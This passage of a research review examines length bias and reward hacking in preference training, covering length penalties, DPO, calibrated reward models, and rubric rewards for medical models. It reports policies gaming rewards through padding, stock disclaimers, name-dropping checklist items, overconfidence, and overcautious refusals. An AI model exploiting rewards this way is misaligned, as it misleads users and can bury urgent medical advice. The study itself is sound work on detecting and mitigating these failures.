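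None of the remedies that Singhal and colleagues tried worked on every dataset. With a length penalty in the reward, training failed to raise the reward on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, the penalty cut answers from 94 tokens to 72, but the simulated raters preferred them to answers from ordinary training only 44% of the time. The researchers also tried discarding comparison pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model was only 52.6% accurate, barely above chance. On Stack, this method produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and they won 57% of comparisons against answers from ordinary training. A policy can evidently improve without growing longer if its reward model has something other than length to learn from.

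### The same habit without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on recorded comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling of new answers during training. It treats the policy's own probabilities as a reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big]$$

This implicit reward is high when the trained policy $\pi$ is more likely than the starting model $\pi_0$ to write answer $y$. Training raises it for chosen answers relative to rejected ones, using the same loss that trains an ordinary reward model. Since no reward model scores new answers, it was unclear whether a policy trained this way could exploit length.

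In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human comparisons, one of dialogues and one of summaries. Chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for rejected ones in the dialogues, and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. From these small differences, the models learned to write answers about twice as long as those in the data.

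On the recorded answers used for training, the implicit reward had almost no correlation with length, so a check on that data would have found little wrong. On answers that the trained policies wrote, length explained 30% to 46% of the implicit reward's variance.

Park and colleagues derived a version of the method with a length penalty of $\alpha$ per token. It adds one term to the loss for each pair:

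$$-\log \sigma\Big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r) + \alpha\big(|y_c| - |y_r|\big)\Big)$$

When the chosen answer $y_c$ is longer than the rejected answer $y_r$, the added term lowers the loss, so the policy learns less from that pair and more from pairs in which the shorter answer won. In one dialogue run, the model trained without the penalty nearly doubled the length of its answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked there. The model trained with the penalty kept improving and finished with a higher win rate at almost half the length. GPT-4 judged the answers without any adjustment for length, which if anything favoured the longer ones.

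### Length-adjusted win rates

A policy's win rate against a fixed set of answers can rise because it writes better answers or because it writes longer ones and the judge favors length. To separate the two effects, the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a widely used set of test instructions, fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices, with terms for the model, the difference in length between the two answers and the difficulty of the instruction. It then sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate.

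For example, if we ignore difficulty and the regression gives a policy 0.2 for general quality and 0.4 for extra length, the raw win rate is $\sigma(0.6)$, about 65%. Removing the length term gives $\sigma(0.2)$, about 55%, which estimates how often the policy would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

The adjustment corrects only for length. If a judge also favours confident wording or technical terms, a policy that uses more of them keeps that advantage. The adjustment also relies on the average effect of length, though length may affect a judge's preferences much more for some instructions than for others.

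### Correcting the reward model for length

A constant penalty per token is right only if every extra token brings the same amount of undeserved reward. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, tested this by training an ordinary reward model, then a small network to predict its scores from answer length alone. Predicted reward rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off, in some cases falling slightly. No constant rate can match that curve, because a rate high enough to cancel the rise among short answers would penalize long ones too much.

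The researchers then trained the reward model further, so that it still predicted human choices but its scores no longer followed the curve. They alternated between refitting the curve and correcting the reward model every eight steps. With Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary reward model had agreed with the person in 80.7% of pairs where they chose the longer answer and in 56.9% where they chose the shorter one. After the correction, the figures were 73.6% and 65.7%, and overall accuracy barely changed.

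The correction also improved policies. When the reward model picked the best of eight answers, the correction raised the length-adjusted win rate from 68.3% to 72.6% and cut the average answer from 148 tokens to 125. A constant penalty gave a win rate of 69.2% and an average of 144 tokens. When the reward models instead labelled pairs for direct preference optimisation, the fitted correction raised the adjusted win rate from 58.6% to 62.2%, while the constant penalty lowered it to 57.7%. However, the fitted curve includes all variation in reward with length, whether or not it is deserved. Very short answers may score badly because they leave things out, and Zhao, Cai and colleagues accept that people's preferences may reasonably depend on length to some extent.

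Counterfactual pairs are meant to separate length from content in the training data. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) trained a reward model on pairs with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with similar lengths but different content. Pairs that hold content steady should be less likely than the counterexamples of Bharadwaj and colleagues to teach a reward model to penalize the feature itself. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a review of such methods, reports that Kim and colleagues raised the length-adjusted win rate of a 3-billion-parameter policy from 19.0% to 37.2% with shorter answers. It notes that this result comes from a single family of models and has no margin of error.

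A developer can also correct a reward model's scores afterwards, without changing the model. Huang and colleagues' 2025 calibration method fits a smooth curve of reward against length over a large set of answers, then subtracts it from the scores. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested this method on the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' study, with 64 sampled answers per question. The correction appeared to work across all AlpacaEval answers taken together, where the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

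But a reward model that picks the best answer compares only answers to the same question. Within questions, the average strength of the correlation between length and score rose slightly after the calibration, from 0.103 to 0.116 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.096 on school mathematics problems. All four newer reward models then favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval and longer ones on mathematics. One of them, AllenAI-Llama-8B, went from picking a correct mathematics solution 71.5% of the time to 67.9%. Fein and colleagues' method, which removes the length direction from the reward models' internal representations, brought the within-question correlation on AlpacaEval closer to zero in all five models.

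Calibration had little effect on AlpacaEval win rates. Against uncorrected selection, the calibrated reward models had length-adjusted win rates between 48.2% and 51.2%. Differences this small are hard to interpret because the length adjustment is imperfect. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which one model's adjusted win rate varied from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed.

### What a length penalty did to confidence and accuracy

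These corrections aim to remove one bias, and most evaluations check whether that bias is gone. Lamparth and colleagues argue that training may then exploit a different bias, which they call reward bias substitution. They tested this by training policies with and without a length penalty.

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already learned to follow instructions. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored its answers to general prompts, and GRPO trained it for 600 steps in groups of four answers. The reward was

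$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

where $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each value from different random seeds.

At $\lambda = 8$, the length penalty subtracts 0.08 per token, so a 12-token caveat lowers an answer's score by 0.96. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.96 means a 72% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. Adding the caveat therefore raises the total score only if it increases the reward model's score by more than 0.96. In the tests on edited answers, most reward models gave lower scores to answers with doubt words, so a caveat that expresses doubt will usually reduce both the reward model's score and the total after the length penalty.

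GRPO discourages the caveat equally strongly at $\lambda = 4$ and $\lambda = 8$ if the answers in a group are otherwise alike, because it divides by the spread of their rewards. When the answers also differ in quality, the larger $\lambda$ discourages the caveat more strongly, because the penalty then accounts for a larger share of the differences in reward.

The table gives averages over the four seeds.

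| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence tracks correctness (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

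TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions. The policy had to give an answer and the probability that it was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the answer with the reference. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence does not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

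At $\lambda = 8$, the policies gave shorter answers, stated slightly more confidence and got far more of the trivia questions wrong, while their multiple-choice scores held steady. The runs at $\lambda = 0$ stayed close to the starting model, so the penalty must have caused the change, rather than reinforcement learning itself. Lamparth and colleagues infer that the penalty moved optimisation pressure from length to confidence, but this explanation is less certain.

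Most of the growth in overconfidence came from lost accuracy. Between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 8$, the gap between average stated confidence and accuracy widened from 0.24 to 0.43, as accuracy fell by 0.15 and confidence rose by 0.04. The policies were wrong more often but did not lower their confidence to match. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

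Stated confidence also differs from a count of hedges, because it is a number the policy gives on request in a test that calls for a very short answer. A policy could drop every caveat from its ordinary answers and still report the same probabilities, or keep its disclaimers and report higher ones. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty removes hedging, but they did not measure hedging in the answers. Their explanation also requires that the trained policies' answers earned more reward for sounding confident, which they did not test.

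Accuracy may have fallen for other reasons. At $\lambda = 8$, cutting 34 tokens adds 2.72 points of reward. That is enough to offset the longer answer's lead even when the reward model's scores imply, by the Bradley-Terry formula, a 94% chance that a person would prefer it. A penalty that strong could remove useful content or teach a terse style that carries over to trivia questions. More refusals or badly formatted replies would also lower measured accuracy, and the researchers did not measure refusals.

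The published averages give some reason to suspect incomplete replies. If all the measures covered the same answers, the usual calibration error would be at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. At $\lambda = 8$ the error is 0.41 and the gap is 0.43, and rounding does not explain the difference. Some replies may have contained no readable probability and counted only towards accuracy.

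Training without a penalty added only 12 tokens to the starting model's average answer length, perhaps because the set-up cut answers off at 256 tokens, so a penalty had little added length to remove. At $\lambda = 4$, the average returned to about where it had started, and the other changes were at or near the limit of statistical significance. The clear damage appeared at $\lambda = 8$, which pushed answers well below the starting length. A moderate penalty that only cancels the growth in length might therefore do little harm.

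An experiment with a single policy, reward model and set of training prompts also cannot show which features training will exploit in general. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied the same kind of penalty to three other policies with a different reward model. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals. Training with a length penalty can thus leave a policy either too cautious or too confident. A separate audit of the Skywork reward model by Wang and colleagues (2026) found other features that training could exploit. Of 17 features tested, the reward model favoured 10 that a strong LLM judge rated unfavourably, including invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official.

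### Removing a bias or moving it

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction's effect by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check how true quality changed and whether any other spurious feature (one that does not contribute to quality) became more or less common.

| Change in true quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
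|---|---|---|
| Better | Successful correction | Improvement with a side effect |
| Same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They also allow for the possibility that a correction's outcome depends on the answers used to build it. For instance, a length correction fitted to human choices might succeed where one fitted to an LLM judge's choices overcorrects.

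Developers usually evaluate a corrected reward model on a fixed test set, where it scores answers that other models wrote earlier. The paper proves that testers can't always use such scores to tell these outcomes apart, even if they know the true quality of every answer. The proof uses a simplified world in which an answer has only three properties: length, another spurious feature such as confidence, and true quality. The original reward adds up all three, and the corrected reward leaves out length. The three properties are uncorrelated in the test set.

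The proof then varies only the starting model. In one model's answers, length may go with quality, while in another's it may go with poor quality. Let $\rho_{LC}$ be the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's answers, and $\rho_{LQ}$ the correlation between length and quality. With a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, removing length from the reward changes the trained policy's averages by

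$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}$$

The correction improves the policy if the starting model's longer answers tend to be worse ($\rho_{LQ} = -0.5$) and harms it by the same amount if they tend to be better ($\rho_{LQ} = +0.5$). The test set gives identical scores in both cases because the test answers and reward models are the same. Adding more test questions or features does not help tell the cases apart as long as the test answers come from somewhere other than the starting model.

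The equation for confidence may explain what happens to hedging. Caveats take up words, so a model's longer answers may express less confidence, which makes $\rho_{LC}$ negative. Removing the reward for length would then raise confidence. The paper's examples of substitution use a positive correlation, which makes the other feature rarer. The definition still counts this as substitution, so a correction that reduced both length and needless jargon would fall in the right-hand column of the table. The proof also holds for a negative correlation, which makes the other feature more common.

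The theorem proves that misleading cases exist, but not how common they are. Test-set scores do have some predictive value in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which test accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with those of PPO training. The proof also requires test answers from a source other than the starting model. If the starting model wrote them, a tester who knows $\beta$ can reweight them to estimate the effect of training, although the estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy writes answers that the starting model almost never would.

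The remedy is to measure the answers that policies produce after training on each reward. A second theorem states that these measurements are enough to identify the outcome, which follows almost directly from how the paper defines the outcomes. The measurements are hard to obtain in practice, because someone has to list the spurious features in advance and find a measure of quality that does not share the reward model's faults. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting models from different families, with either best-of-n selection or a short training run. They suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), partly because they found a link between length and sycophancy in the answers of eight released models.

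They also recommend reporting the spread of rewards before and after a correction. Halving every reward leaves all rankings, and so all accuracy scores, unchanged, but in training with a fixed drift penalty it has the same effect as doubling the penalty. A correction that shrinks rewards could therefore seem to make a policy less verbose only because the policy learned less.

### Thirty published corrections

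Lamparth and colleagues applied this standard to 30 published works on correcting preference training. None reported enough to show that its correction worked. Twelve showed better results from the trained or selected answers but did not track the other features needed to rule out substitution. Thirteen did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on the quality of those answers. In the other five, measured quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of them the evidence came from re-tests by Lamparth and colleagues.

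A method can fall short of this standard and still work, and some of the evidence of harm is open to question. The review's evidence against Park and colleagues' length penalty comes from the summarisation runs with the weakest drift penalty, where the win rate fell from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues called the decline on summaries statistically insignificant, but with 256 answers per setting, an 11-point drop is about 2.5 standard errors, which supports the reviewers. However, GPT-4 was the judge and tends to favour longer answers, so part of the drop may reflect that preference for length rather than a loss of quality. The same doubt applies to Singhal and colleagues' balanced data on RLCD, where the simulated raters preferred ordinary training.

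Independent replications have also given mixed results. One well-known method, ODIN, gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality and uses only the quality output in training. Its developers found that it produced better policies at the same answer length. Bu and colleagues (2025) found no advantage over an uncorrected reward model (28% wins, 31% losses), but they did not compare answers of equal length. Kim and colleagues measured a lower length-adjusted win rate with ODIN than without it, but their ODIN policy also did worse than the model it started from, so the training run may have failed.

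Bu and colleagues' own method varies the weight on length with the prompt, since some questions need long answers. The policy trained with it won 37% of comparisons against one trained without a length correction and lost 28%, and its answers averaged 228 tokens rather than 261. Balanced data and ODIN had each more than doubled the reward model's errors on prompts where people preferred the longer answer, which is direct evidence that a uniform correction can penalise needed detail along with padding.

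None of the 30 works measured confidence in the trained policies' answers, so they cannot settle whether length corrections suppress hedging. Counting caveats at each penalty strength, with those that match the evidence counted separately from boilerplate, would test this more directly than stated probabilities do. A correction that passed this test could still have side effects that nobody had measured. Neither the recommended minimum list nor the penalty experiment's list of features includes name-dropping, although the audit of that experiment's reward model found that the model favoured a made-up quotation from an official.

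## Training on checklists of criteria

A rubric divides a score into criteria, so developers can see which ones earned the points. Shan and Shao list Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the released models whose developers report using rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation. The reward is usually still the sum of the points. Two research teams trained medical models on such sums, and in both cases the rubric scores rose, but LLM judges that did not see the rubrics preferred the answers the models gave before this training. One team attributes this mainly to what the rubrics leave out, and the other to adding the points together.

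### Why a sum pays for breadth

Suppose a rubric for a medical question has ten criteria of equal weight. The most important is telling the user to go to an emergency department. Answer A does so and meets three other criteria, so it scores 0.4. Answer B never mentions the emergency department but meets six easy criteria, such as advising the user to rest, drink water and keep a symptom diary. It scores 0.6, so training reinforces B over A.

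Giving the key decision a larger weight helps only up to a point. If the decision had a weight of 4 and the other nine criteria kept a weight of 1, A would score 7/13 and B 6/13. But an answer that missed the decision and met all nine other criteria would score 9/13, more than A.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) adds that a sum takes no account of difficulty. If a policy meets criterion $j$ with probability $p_j$, its expected reward is

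$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, p_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

If all criteria have equal weight, a given rise in $p_j$ counts the same for an emergency decision as for a reminder to drink water. A small model may not reliably get the decision right, but it can easily add the reminder. This is an argument about the incentive, and only experiments can show whether training follows it.

One alternative is to sort the criteria into groups and give credit for a group only when the answer meets every criterion in it. A complete group earns the combined weight of its criteria, $W_k$:

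$$\tilde r = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{j \in \text{group } k} c_j}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $c_j$ is again 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. The table applies this to the two answers.

| Group | Criteria | A meets | B meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency decision and the reasons for it | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Possible causes | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Care at home | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| **Score as a sum** | | 0.4 | 0.6 |
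| **Score by complete groups** | | 0.4 | 0 |

Grouping changes how much each criterion is worth. Under the sum, each criterion in the first group adds 0.1. Under grouping, it adds 0.4 if the other three are met and nothing otherwise. If the policy meets each of those three half the time, independently, the fourth adds 0.4 × 0.5³ = 0.05 on average. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the fourth adds about 0.29. Meeting a few easy criteria in isolation therefore loses most of its value, while completing a nearly finished group becomes worth much more.

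The result depends on the choice of groups. If B's six easy criteria formed a separate group, B would keep its 0.6. Grouping also gives no credit for partial progress within a group, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce when none of the sampled answers completes one. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), a guide to writing rubrics for training, warns that partial credit can go to confidently wrong answers. As a compromise, it recommends that each criterion test the smallest meaningful unit of an answer, which may be larger than a single fact.

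### Presence-based and absence-based criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues call a criterion presence-based if it rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Absence-based criteria reward an answer for being correct or for leaving something out. Presence-based criteria made up 90.2% of the weight in their training rubrics.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 12,519 medical prompts. With a weak judge scoring its answers during training, the model increasingly earned points that better judges rejected. To see what goes wrong when the judge applies the rubric well, the researchers repeated the run with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. It agreed with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 92.1% of criteria.

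The panel then compared the trained policy with the untrained model on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The panel reached a clear majority both times on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these it chose the trained policy when it had the rubric and the untrained model when it didn't.

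The judges also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities without the rubric. The changes in the table come from unrounded scores.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
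| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the numbers of factual claims and false claims both rose. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt from different stages of training. Answers that met more presence-based criteria contained more false claims (a correlation of +0.20), but not a larger share of false claims (−0.01). The policy therefore probably made more mistakes because it made more claims, without each claim becoming less reliable. This could account for much of the fall in factual correctness, since the judges' scale counts errors. A score of 5 means one or two false claims and a score of 3 means three or four, so a longer answer with the same error rate scores lower.

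The next table shows how often answers met each type of criterion.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
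| Verified correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Something to leave out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Scores rose most on the criteria for disclaimers. An answer meets one of these criteria simply by advising the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action. Multiplying each increase by its share of the weight shows that disclaimers accounted for about a fifth of the rise in the total score, although they had only a twelfth of the weight. Specific statements accounted for almost half. The policy thus learned both to add disclaimers and to state more of the facts that the rubrics required. Mahmoud and colleagues did not distinguish stock disclaimers from warnings that fitted the case.

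The judges who worked without the rubric were still instructed to pay special attention to false claims, and to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but the answers it penalizes closely resemble the ones that training had produced. Other instructions might have led to a smaller reversal. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one policy in each setting, and they describe their evidence about the role of presence-based criteria as correlational.

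### Higher coverage, less appropriate advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal in another medical model, this time over three training runs with different random seeds. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a smaller Alibaba model, on prompts from RubricHub, a public collection with rubrics written by language models. Mahmoud and colleagues had also used RubricHub. Training ran for 300 steps of GRPO without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and ByteDance's Doubao-mini was the training judge.

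The researchers evaluated the policy on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the grader. Coverage is the score on each conversation's own rubric, which is similar to what the training rewarded. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, written by physicians and kept out of training, for whether the answer makes the right decision for the user. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. In a repeat of the runs, most of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 steps, when it fell from 55.8 to 35.9.

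One HealthBench user writes only "My baby has a fever." Two of the physicians' criteria apply. The first requires the answer to recommend care with suitable urgency, without burying the referral in text. The second requires it to either ask for the missing details or explain what to do in each likely situation. The trained policy's answer was 10,890 characters long and met neither criterion.

The drop in appropriateness depends on the judge. It was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.3 with GPT-5.6-luna, and only 8.2 with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge. Doubao-lite passed the trained model's answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it on about 45% of the physicians' criteria, compared with 27.5% for the untrained model's answers. The trained model's answers may often have contained the right advice but made it hard to find, and the two judges may differ in whether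 they pass such answers.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts matched those of physicians almost as well as physicians' verdicts matched each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). On criteria about complex responses, the gap was wider, at 0.45 against 0.57. When the judges compared whole answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of the pairs with a clear verdict, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 94%. Physicians wrote the criteria, but none graded these policies' answers, so the direction of the change is better established than its size.

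### Edits that raise the score before any training

The paper's proposed remedy is a version of grouping called ProRubric. A language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description. It also gives each group a failure clause, a condition that cancels all credit for that group.

In one training prompt, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The prompt's 32 criteria became four groups. An answer fails the emergency group if it does not recommend urgent medical evaluation, does not tell the user to avoid eating and drinking, or presents the situation as non-urgent. This group has 59 of the 233 points, while the group on possible causes has 118. Because the group scores are added together, an answer that failed the emergency group could still earn about three-quarters of the points.

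Before training any policy, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward. The table shows these changes, in points out of 100, for the ordinary sum, the same criteria grouped but not reworded, and the full method.

| Edit to the answer | Sum | Same criteria, grouped | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
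| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

This is direct evidence of a reward for name-dropping. With summed scoring, naming a checklist item raised the score by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 8.7), although the answer did nothing with the item. Naming only the topic didn't raise the score, so the name has to match something on the checklist. Grouping removed the gain from naming an item.

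Grouping did much less to protect the key advice. Deleting it lowered the score by 0.9 points under the sum, a smaller change than rewording caused, and by only 2.2 under the full method. One likely reason is that the untrained model seldom completed the group containing the advice, so it had little credit to lose. When credit depends on completing a group, a policy loses much credit for a missed decision only if it usually gets the rest of the group right.

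Adding correct and relevant material that no criterion required produced the largest gain of any edit, raising the reward under the sum by 22.7 points, three times as much as naming an item. The full method did not remove this incentive. On 35 medical prompts where the researchers could match the amount of added text, the gain was 41.4 points under the sum and 48.8 under the full method.

### Shorter answers and regrouped criteria

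The researchers then trained policies with different changes to the reward. Each trained result in the table is an average over three seeds, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
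| Sum, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, plus one appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Full method | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Full method, with partial credit for groups | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| Full method, plus one appropriateness criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

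Length cannot fully explain the loss in appropriateness. Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points. Grouping the same criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, although answers stayed nearly as long. The clearest comparison is the version with partial credit, whose answers were almost the same length as those from the model trained on the sum but scored 10 points higher on appropriateness.

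Giving credit for a group of criteria only when an answer meets all of them doesn't seem to be essential. Partial credit worked about as well, and so did having the judge read the whole checklist and give one overall score. Under all of these rewards, the policy can't collect points for a single criterion in isolation. Putting the whole rubric in one group led to similar appropriateness (36.9) but lower coverage (33.5), probably because all the answers in about two-thirds of the GRPO groups received the same reward, which gave the policy nothing to learn from.

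The length test is limited, however, because even the shortened answers averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's average, which is long enough to bury a referral. Adding a drift penalty made answers much shorter. With $\beta = 0.01$, the full method's answers averaged 4,900 characters and scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage. At the same setting, the sum's answers still averaged 12,300 characters and scored 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on coverage. The sum's appropriateness recovered only at $\beta = 0.04$, to 49.3, where its coverage was less than 2 points above the untrained model's. In these reinforcement learning runs, appropriateness exceeded 45 only when answers averaged less than 5,000 characters.

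None of these rewards restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level, but ordinary fine-tuning raised it above that level. Training the same model to imitate a set of answers released with RubricHub raised appropriateness to 66.3 and matched the full method's coverage. Each of those answers was the best of six by rubric score, so choosing answers by rubric score did not in itself make the advice less appropriate. Appropriateness fell when the policy repeatedly adjusted its own answers to raise the score. Imitation did, however, lower accuracy on medical exam questions by 5.7 points.

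The judges also disagree about whether the full method improves on the untrained model. In comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 33% of the pairs with a clear verdict, while GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 80%.

### Missing penalties or additive scoring

If missing penalties are the main problem, adding them to the sum should fix it. One result in the table supports this. Adding the appropriateness criterion raised the sum's score from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. An answer meets this criterion if it is direct, stays within scope and suits the user.

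But that criterion has nearly the same requirements as the physicians' criteria used in the evaluation, and it carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight. The training judge applied it crudely and failed 54% of the untrained model's answers. That rose to 82% when the researchers added terms from the rubric, but only to 57% when they deleted the key sentence. The criterion therefore discouraged adding detail much more than leaving out advice.

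*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three other changes to the sum on the same model and medical prompts that Mahmoud and colleagues had used, and none helped much. The first added two general criteria, which required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. The second gave more weight to the existing absence-based criteria. The third added new criteria during training, based on comparisons between the policy's answers and the untrained model's.

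Their own reward adds a second measurement, precision, which is the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. Each criterion has one unit of credit, divided equally among the sentences that address it. If four sentences make the same point, each gets a quarter. The judge sets a threshold for each answer, and sentences below it count as unnecessary. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and coverage $C$:

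$$F_1 = \frac{2PC}{P + C}$$

The harmonic mean stays low if either number is low. Suppose 80% of the sentences in answer A from the earlier example are necessary and correct, but only 30% of those in answer B are. A, with coverage of 0.4, scores 0.53, and B, with coverage of 0.6, scores 0.40.

| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Preferred to the untrained model | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
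| Untrained model | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Sum, plus two general criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Sum, heavier absence-based criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Sum, with criteria added during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Overall preference, no sum | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| Harmonic mean | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

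The policy trained on the harmonic mean kept most of the gain in coverage, and its answers were 2.6 times shorter than those of the policy trained on the sum. GPT-5.4 compared the answers using the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues, which favour concise and accurate answers. With a different prompt, it preferred the policy trained on the harmonic mean 84.8% of the time.

This result does not show which explanation is right, because the new reward both adds a penalty and stops using a simple sum. Ryu and colleagues partly separated the two changes by training on the plain average of precision and coverage. That policy had the highest precision of all, 55.3, but its coverage was only 26.2. A plain average is still additive, so additive rewards do not always lead to bloated answers. This one did not because precision made up half of the reward.

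The form of the penalty probably matters as well as its weight. If a yes-or-no criterion requires every part of an answer to be necessary, all of a policy's sampled answers may fail it, and GRPO then cannot use it to tell them apart. Precision, by contrast, rises a little with each redundant sentence the policy leaves out.

But measuring precision from the rubric treats any sentence that addresses no criterion as unnecessary, even if a reader would want it. An accurate warning or expression of doubt that the rubric's writers did not think of would lower the reward, just as filler does.

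Other work suggests that adding up criterion scores can also make penalties already in the rubric ineffective. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained Qwen3-4B on general chat prompts and tracked different types of criteria separately. The total score kept rising while conciseness scores steadily fell, and the model met more of the other criteria by listing irrelevant or redundant content.

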